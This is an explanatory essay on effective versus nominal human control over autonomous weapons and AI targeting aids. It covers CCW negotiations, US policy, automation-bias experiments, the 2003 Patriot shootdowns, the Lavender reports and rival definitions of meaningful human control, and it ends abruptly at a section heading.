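# Effective and nominal human control over the use of force, and how the definition of control shapes arms control

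## Weapons that choose targets, and why human control became a treaty question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. United Nations documents often call this a "lethal autonomous weapons system", or LAWS. The weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a target profile, the set of readings that count as a target. States broadly agree that people should keep control over such weapons, but they disagree about what control requires. The definition of control determines which weapons a treaty would forbid.

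Suppose one operator watches a truck on a video feed for twenty minutes, asks a colleague about the building beside it, concludes that the truck is carrying ammunition, and fires. Another receives a list of forty locations from a computer and approves it because that is his job. Both men ordered an attack, and the records would show each as the human who authorised it, but the second could not check why any location was on his list or find out if the list was wrong.

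Control is nominal when a person has a formal role in the use of force but lacks the information, time, ability or authority to change the outcome. It is effective when a person's decision, made with understanding, determines whether and within what limits force is used.

The man with the list is not, strictly speaking, using an autonomous weapon. His computer is a decision-support system, software that recommends targets to a person who formally decides. A treaty about weapons that select targets without human intervention might therefore not cover him, however little he contributed to the decision. A person who launches an autonomous weapon may have thought hard about where to send it, even though they may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on artificial intelligence,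 which some of these weapons do not use. Many military drones fall outside the definition because a remote operator picks the targets.

### The steps of an attack, and the "loop"

Firing comes at the end of a long process. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists what "control" includes for a military: collecting intelligence, analysing the context, identifying the target, determining that the attack will be discriminate, calculating proportionality, and deciding to attack. Software can help with much of this while people still decide what to strike. The dispute centres on the critical functions of identifying, selecting and engaging (attacking) a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) divided the process slightly differently in 2014, into acquiring, tracking, selecting and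 attacking.

The US military distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), an internal policy known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Software may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as a person makes the selection. The reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), clarifies that a specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so an operator who tells the weapon to hit any tank of a given type has not selected a target.

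The man with the list seems to pass this test, since he approves each location. (The directive also demands an interface that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions, and his would probably fail that.)

Much of the debate uses looser terms, which describe a person's place relative to a "loop" of finding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks without supervision. These terms roughly match the 2012 directive's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and other autonomous weapons, although the word "loop" does not appear in the directive.

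These labels describe a person's position but not their influence, which can be weak in the loop and strong on it. Both of the imagined operators are in the loop. The crew of a warship with an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is at most on the loop, because the gun picks its own targets. Yet the crew knows what the sensors respond to and chooses where and for how long to leave the gun switched on. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from a British organisation that works on weapons law, reports that people defend the lawfulness of such weapons on these grounds. That crew may have a better idea of what its weapon will hit than the man in the loop has of what is on his list. A person on the loop can also have little real control. They need time to notice an error and stop the attack, and must resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its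 failure to raise an alert, without adequate checking.

The labels mislead even people who follow the subject closely. *New US policy*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes the 2012 directive as requiring that a human always be "in-the-loop" for decisions on lethal force. But the directive's text let human-supervised weapons select and engage targets other than people to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships, and it allowed senior officials to approve more than that.

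Officials still use this vocabulary. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that revised US targeting doctrine contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Even if that is true, it doesn't establish whether that person could catch a mistake.

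### The law and the forum

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and never to aim at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

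Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can apply these rules. Human Rights Watch, speaking also for Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, told an Irish parliamentary committee in April 2026 that machines would struggle to read tone of voice or body language as people do. Better software could weaken that objection. Article 36 argued that nobody can state where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, so proportionality calls for a moral judgement, not a solution that engineers could find and test. If that is right, better software would not answer the objection. By contrast, a British defence ministry doctrine note of 2011 had treated distinction and proportionality as problems that were very hard for a machine but that artificial intelligence might one day solve.

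States took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts or prohibits conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, mostly through separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want. Consensus also gives drafters good reason to choose words that each government can interpret in its own way, such as "control".

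According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group is open to every party, states outside the Convention, international organisations and NGOs. It develops recommendations but cannot make law. Because it needs consensus, whole rounds of work have ended without agreement. The GGE that began in 2020, for example, finished in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report.

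From 2018 onwards, the same options came up every year. Some states wanted a legally binding instrument, which in this forum would most naturally be a new CCW protocol. Others preferred a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies, or no new measures. A protocol creates legal duties for each state that consents to it. A political declaration only announces principles, so a government that ignores it may face embarrassment and diplomatic pressure but breaks no treaty.

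In a protocol, the phrase about human control would separate lawful from unlawful weapons, so a state developing such weapons will fight over an adjective that it might accept in a declaration. Since the end of 2023 the GGE has had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so diplomats have argued over the wording without knowing whether it would become law. The Review Conference of November 2026 left that question open for another two years.

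### Two formulas

By the time of the first Geneva meeting in 2014, two phrases were already in circulation, and they pulled in different directions.

The American policy, Directive 3000.09 of 21 November 2012, came first. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means the weapon must allow judgement, but the requirement does not oblige anyone to exercise it in a given attack. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". Presumably the level was meant to vary with the weapon and the situation.

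In practice, the directive controls these weapons largely through an approval procedure. Ordinary procurement covers semi-autonomous weapons, defensive human-supervised systems, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. In cases of urgent military need, the Department can waive every condition of that review except the legal one. The directive bans no class of weapon outright. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, interprets the directive as leaving commanders and operators responsible for obeying IHL. The Department kept the formula when it reissued the directive in January 2023, which Human Rights Watch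 (2023) considered a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity. In June 2026 the president ordered a further update through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But the 2011 doctrine note had described the move from a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. If both statements were official policy, "human control" could not mean much. On 23 April 2013 Article 36 responded with a paper calling for "meaningful human control over individual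 attacks", and UNIDIR credits it with coining the term. Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the same day, according to its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

Article 36 gave three minimum requirements. First, the operator and those who plan the attack need information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

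The list matters less than the argument behind it. The paper points out that no one imagines a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human having set some parameters for its mission. If setting parameters were enough to count as human control, the requirement would exclude no conceivable weapon. The same reasoning applies to the trigger. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. The man with the list meets the requirement of positive action but not that of information.

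The two formulas therefore differ in when they apply as well as in wording. A weapon can satisfy the American formula on the test range, before any war begins, whereas Article 36's formula applies to each attack, so the same weapon might satisfy it over open sea and fail it over a town. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, but holds that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require fresh and timely thought about target, context and effects.

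### Why control, and not autonomy

A ban on autonomous weapons seems to need a definition of autonomy, and there was none that states accepted. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, starts from this difficulty. A low threshold for autonomy would ban anti-missile systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which militaries have used for years without arousing much concern, while a high threshold might ban nothing. Lord Astor described fully autonomous systems as ones that make "high-level decisions" from very complex inputs, and a government with no such weapons can agree to ban them without giving up anything it has. Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems*, the notes of a meeting with British officials, includes the view that another approach could be more productive than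 concentrating on definitions at that stage.

Focusing on human control shifts the inquiry from the machine to the person. UNIDIR saw several advantages in this. Diplomats and the public can discuss control without technical training, and nobody has to forecast developments in robotics. The idea also fits IHL, which already assigns responsibility to people, and leaves room for ethical objections that a purely legal test would exclude. UNIDIR compared it with two alternatives. The first was to ask only how predictably a weapon complies with IHL, which testers can in theory measure, but this assumes that existing law already covers every ethical concern. The second was to require human intent behind every potentially lethal attack, which leaves unclear whether the intent must be the designer's, the programmer's, the commander's or the operator's.

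UNIDIR found people using "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. Some thought it required a person to make every critical decision, while others thought that careful design and reliable performance could provide it without a human in the loop for each attack. Existing weapons also posed a problem again. In 2014, the analyst Paul Scharre observed that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control raised in Geneva that May.

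UNIDIR was fairly relaxed about the vagueness. IHL already relies on terms that its treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering", and a loose phrase can start a discussion. Vagueness is a bigger problem when a prohibition depends on the phrase. By April 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) was describing fully autonomous weapons, in a memorandum to CCW delegates, as those that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that wording, a weapon is fully autonomous if it lacks such control, so no one can say which weapons the ban covers without first defining control. The man with the list has a place in the chain of command and a button to press, but a definition has to settle what else must be true of his part in the attack for it to count as control.

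## How human control becomes nominal

Nobody has forbidden the man with the list of forty locations to say no, but his control can still fail. He may see the machine's conclusion but not the reasons for it, or have no time to check it. He may have got used to the machine being right, or have lost the skill needed to check it. He may also lack the authority to refuse, or the consequences of refusing may be too serious for him. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others. For example, ten extra minutes will not help him check a conclusion if he has no information to check it against.

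The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) told the GGE that states might build weapons with oversight that was "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" only in name. Such oversight, it said, would make a weapon look lawful without acting as a failsafe. It added that current wars had already produced examples, but described none in detail. The evidence therefore has to come from laboratory experiments, which measure errors precisely but in artificial conditions, and from a few wartime cases, where much of the record is secret.

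### Conclusions without the grounds

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which an officer could, at least in principle, have followed branch by branch. Newer systems learn patterns from large datasets. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Some systems also rank possible courses of action, so the officer receives a short ordered list after software has done most of the evaluation.

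Merging intelligence sources into a single output can hide disagreements between them. Suppose a satellite image shows a truck at a warehouse, an intercepted call mentions the warehouse, and an older report places a family there. If the system shows the officer only a location and a score of 0.87, the officer doesn't see the report about the family, which is the only item that might have made them stop.

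A written explanation may not restore effective control. Wood and colleagues note that developers advertise language models for drafting briefings and narrative explanations. But such an explanation is also machine output, and the officer can check it only with access to the original image or intercept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) review earlier research in *What is Human in Judgment?* and report that the best designs push users to verify a recommendation independently, while explanations that are simplistic or demand too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust.

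How well an officer can check software's output depends on the task. When software marks a tank in a photograph, the officer can look at the photograph. But if it flags a man because his movements and phone contacts resemble a militant's, the officer may have no way to confirm that he is one. This fits the main argument of Wood and colleagues that a criticism of one military AI system often doesn't apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean.

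### Too little time

The enemy sometimes determines how much time a person has to decide whether to use force. A crew facing an incoming missile may have a minute, and no rule can lengthen it. Someone reviewing a list of buildings as proposed targets could usually take longer, because most buildings will still be there hours later. If the reviewer has only seconds for each building, the reviewer's own side has usually imposed that limit.

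The pressure on human control tends to come from the volume of targets. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The old cell needed more than two thousand support staff, and the new one needed twenty. If the output is comparable, each person now handles about a hundred times as many targets. Many of the two thousand presumably did clerical work that is no longer needed, but others may have noticed when something about a target looked wrong.

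### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not alert them. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's bad instruction even though better information is available.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the classic experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on course while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges never were. Out of a hundred events, the aid failed to announce six that called for a response. Students with the aid missed 41% of these, and students without it missed 3%. The aid also gave six recommendations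 that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 65% of them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

These students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can know that a machine errs, and even overestimate how often, yet still not check it. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

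Professional pilots did much the same. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, though they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

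Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events (omission errors) and to follow false instructions (commission errors). Training that described automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant improvement among pilots when the experimenters imposed accountability, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots were also liable to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared, so an approver's later account of what he checked may be unreliable.

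A serious objection to applying these results to soldiers is that some of the automation bias recorded in laboratories may be lack of effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. This is a good reason not to assume that soldiers would follow 65% of false prompts. But someone who approves forty locations a shift and never learns what happened at any of them may also have little reason to make an effort.

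Two later experiments used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

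People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more. Their measure includes changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People who had failed every practice round of the task changed their answers over 25% of the time after the advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

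In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice only, after adjusting for practice scores and background, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of all rounds in the main comparison.

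This is encouraging evidence that trained people need not defer to a machine. But the experiment could not detect omission errors, and wrong answers had no lethal consequences. Participants also made their own judgement before they saw the algorithm's. Someone approving a machine's list sees its answer first and may never form his own, so he has no earlier answer to stick to. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser, human or algorithm, had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that whoever writes the description influences the decision.

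More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators get very little practice at spotting a machine's errors when it is nearly always right.

Operators' skills fade for the same reason. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist, later at the US Army Research Laboratory. He argues that operators who mostly watch are slower to notice abnormal events and take over, and that they lose basic proficiency over the years. Automation therefore often increases the need for training, though its buyers tend to expect it to reduce that need. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

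### Patriot in 2003

Hawley writes about Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

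The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

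The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, but the inquiry found faults in the software, equipment and doctrine. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered types from all over the world but could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals in use. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. Under their doctrine, Patriot operators were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

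The crew had little information, little time and training that discouraged doubt, and they were looking for something very rare. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a US Defense Science Board task force counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first thirty days of the war, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, a rate chosen purely for illustration, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five.

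The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a human check. According to Hawley, they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the system in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. He had either not known that or forgotten it. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's own seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

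Article 36 had asked that a human start each attack by a positive action. Here a human action did start the attack, but the man who took it did not intend to attack anything. A US Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. The board also criticised that training for relying on "rote drills". Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

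The Army later changed its procedures and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned. US rules required "positive human control" of such systems throughout this period. Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience people thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy it.

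### The price of refusing

A person with the information, time and skill they need may still be unable to change the outcome. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's own procedures might tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed would look like one with automation bias, but training him to be more sceptical would not help, because people above him would have made the decision to rely on the machine.

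Perhaps more often, people are allowed to refuse but take a risk by doing so. If the man with the list approves a wrong location, strangers are harmed and he may never hear of it, but if he rejects a correct one, the target may escape and a superior may ask him why. The risk to the Patriot crew was more personal, since they could have died if they had ignored a real anti-radiation missile.

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which ought to make refusing easier. But an organisation can reverse this effect by making approval routine and requiring a written justification for refusal, so that refusing becomes the action a person has to defend. We can learn little about this from the experiments, because their volunteers could reject advice without being penalised. An operator without real power may still be blamed afterwards,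 as the recommended reprimand shows, though who should answer for a strike is a separate legal question.

Authority to fire can also move so far up the chain of command that the weapon becomes useless. Hawley reports that after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This kept a human decision in every engagement, but units often have too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more ballistic missiles came, so the arrangement was never tested in that war.

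### Lavender

The Patriot crews were defending themselves and others against what looked like incoming missiles, but the Gaza war raised the problem for planned attacks on individuals. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

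The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Other reporting also casts doubt on the 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They see the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision came earlier, when someone set the level of confidence the system had to reach before it marked a person. Whether that decision counts as control over each later attack depends on what the commanders understood about the errors they were accepting, and on whether anyone looked for those errors afterwards.

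If the officers' account is right, lack of time was only part of the problem. Checking that a target is male can catch a case where the system has pointed to a woman by mistake, but even an hour spent on that check would not reveal that the system had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

### Target recommendation in the Iran strikes

In the 2026 war against Iran, Kahn and colleagues write, citing a Bloomberg report from March, US Central Command used Maven software extensively, and information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. They call such software a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

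Press reports in 2026 also linked language models to target recommendations in these strikes. It is unconfirmed whether the models proposed targets or only summarised intelligence on targets that analysts or other software had already found. It is also unclear how long people spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected. The Pentagon official's assurance in June about a human in the loop did not resolve these questions.

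The speed refers to how quickly information reached commanders, so it is not by itself evidence of careless approval. Commanders could in principle have used the time they saved to check targets or to attack more of them, and the number of targets suggests that they used some of it to attack more.

### A thousand nominations

A hypothetical example shows why the quality of review matters. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers approve every correct nomination and catch some of the wrong ones.

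| Share of wrong nominations caught | Wrong nominations approved | Wrong share of the approved list |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

In all three cases a human has approved every target on the final list, so all three would satisfy a rule that required only human approval.

One person can review the 1,000 nominations in 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each. Ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people. A military that bought the software to save staff will not want to hire them. The longer review is useful only if reviewers can consult information beyond the machine's output. If they spent the ten minutes rereading a score, they might still catch only 5% of the errors.

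The share of errors that reviewers catch can also be misleading. If reviewers rejected half of the 1,000 nominations by tossing a coin, they would catch about 50 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject about 450 correct ones, and 10% of the approved nominations would still be wrong. To count as careful, reviewers have to reject a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the correct ones.

### People err without machines too

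Defenders can reply that these systems should be judged against human performance, which is often bad. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. On this account, more deference to the machine would have saved the passengers. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot, and that defending against one requires a high degree of automation.

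The 1999 experiment partly supports this reply. Students with the automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid helped more on the events it handled correctly than it hurt on the ones it got wrong.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who simply obeyed it would have scored 88. The averages Skitka reports imply that the students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 mistakes but went wrong on about five events where it had been right. They therefore scored barely higher than the aid would have alone, although they did better than people working without it.

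People debating military systems often confuse two questions, whether the software is more accurate than people and whether human reviewers have any effect on its decisions. A fair test would use past cases in which investigators had established what the target really was. People working alone, the software alone, and people reviewing the software's recommendations would each decide the same cases, with the same intelligence and time limit. The test would count wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals. Comparing the software with unaided people would show which is more accurate. Comparing the software alone with the reviewed software would show whether the reviewers have any effect, which is the question of control.

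Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much harm follows, because software also changes the number of attacks. Suppose unaided staff choose 100 targets and get 20 wrong, while staff with software choose 1,000 and get 100 wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrongly chosen targets rises fivefold. GCSP told delegates that there was clear evidence that AI-enabled targeting had not reduced civilian casualties. Even if that is right, casualties depend on the number of strikes and how much civilian harm commanders are willing to accept, as well as on accuracy.

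Armed forces hold most of the records needed for such a test, and many are secret. The records are also biased, because investigators tend to look into strikes that someone has complained about. If nobody visits the site of a wrongful strike, the file may well list it as a success.

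## What makes control effective: the competing definitions

An army trying to fix the failures at the Patriot batteries would probably want better information, more time, better training and a real power to refuse. Most definitions of meaningful human control include some version of that list. They differ on who needs these things and when, and on whether anyone must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

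### The main accounts

Article 36 (2016) reworked its three requirements of 2013 into four elements in a background paper for the Geneva experts' meeting of April 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users know how it works and how it will respond. The people who plan the attack need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place, including which objects match the target profile but are not intended targets. Someone must judge and act in time, and a weapon that runs for a long period may also need a way for someone to intervene. Accountability has to cover the commander and the people who build the weapon, maintain it and supply the information.

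*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) examined weapons already in service to determine what control over them consists of. It identified three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use. In a statement the next month, CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, specified that the testing should take place in a realistic operating environment. None of the three components includes the power to stop a weapon after launch.

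In May 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had called for stricter human control, with three conditions that Crootof (2016) quotes in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. They must think actively about the target, with enough time to deliberate. They must also have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

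*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on a theory of moral responsibility. It draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to help a stranger in the street but be unable to leave the house, because the process that governs his behaviour does not respond to those reasons. The paper applies both conditions to people and machines working together.

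Their tracking condition requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Besides producing the right result, the system must be one that would have behaved differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. They mention an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies accurately, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

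The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that an organisation cannot meet this condition just by declaring someone responsible. That person also needs the right training, and the system has to make it technically possible for them to act.

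Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher gave a shorter definition of control in a 2019 paper for NATO. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports it as the human capacity to make informed choices in time to influence a system, so as to achieve a desired result or limit harm. This makes it possible to separate meaningful from effective control. A choice is meaningful if the person understands it and has time to make it, and control is effective if the choice then changes what happens. Control must be both to be more than nominal. If an officer sees and understands a mistake and orders an abort, but enemy jamming blocks the order, the choice is meaningful but has no effect. The man with the list may have the reverse problem, if he can cancel any strike with one keystroke but has no idea which ones to cancel.

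### One weapon, several verdicts

In a hypothetical attack, an officer sends a loitering munition to destroy a truck-mounted air-defence radar. The munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. For two hours, it will attack anything that emits this radar's signal inside a square ten kilometres on each side. In tests, it recognised the signal almost every time, and the officer has trained with it. Photographs from that morning show one such radar, in an empty field, but the square also contains a village with a school. Nobody can contact the munition after launch.

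The radar in the field switches on, and the munition destroys it and hurts no civilians. Was the attack under human control?

| Account | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | No | Nobody can see changes in the area or abort |
| Article 36 | Doubtful | Trucks and people can move during two hours without contact |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably yes | Whether the morning's photographs are enough to ensure lawfulness |
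| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | The munition would also have attacked the radar beside the school |
| Boardman and Butcher | Only up to launch | Nobody can prevent an unwanted effect afterwards |

The officer satisfies tracing, since he understands the weapon and knows that he will have to answer for it. The munition responds to a radar signal, while the officer's reasons also include the children. If the truck had driven to the school, the munition would still have attacked it, against the officer's reasons. The munition therefore fails tracking, even though the truck happened to stay in the field.

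If the officer shrinks the square to the field and its surroundings, the truck beside the school is outside the area where the munition can strike. The attack is then acceptable under almost every account, though ICRAC would still object. Much therefore depends on the limits people set before launch.

The accounts also disagree about the man with the list. He fails the tests of Article 36 and of Horowitz and Scharre, which both require an informed decision. It is less clear whether the system meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. They do not specify whose reasons the system must track, and they accept that these may belong to a designer or a policy-maker rather than the operator. If the software reflects the commander's reasons well and the commander understands its errors, the system could meet both conditions even though the man contributes nothing. They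 call the conditions necessary, so meeting both would not prove that anyone has control. In this case the man's approval would be a formality, and any control would belong to someone else.

### Weapons already in service

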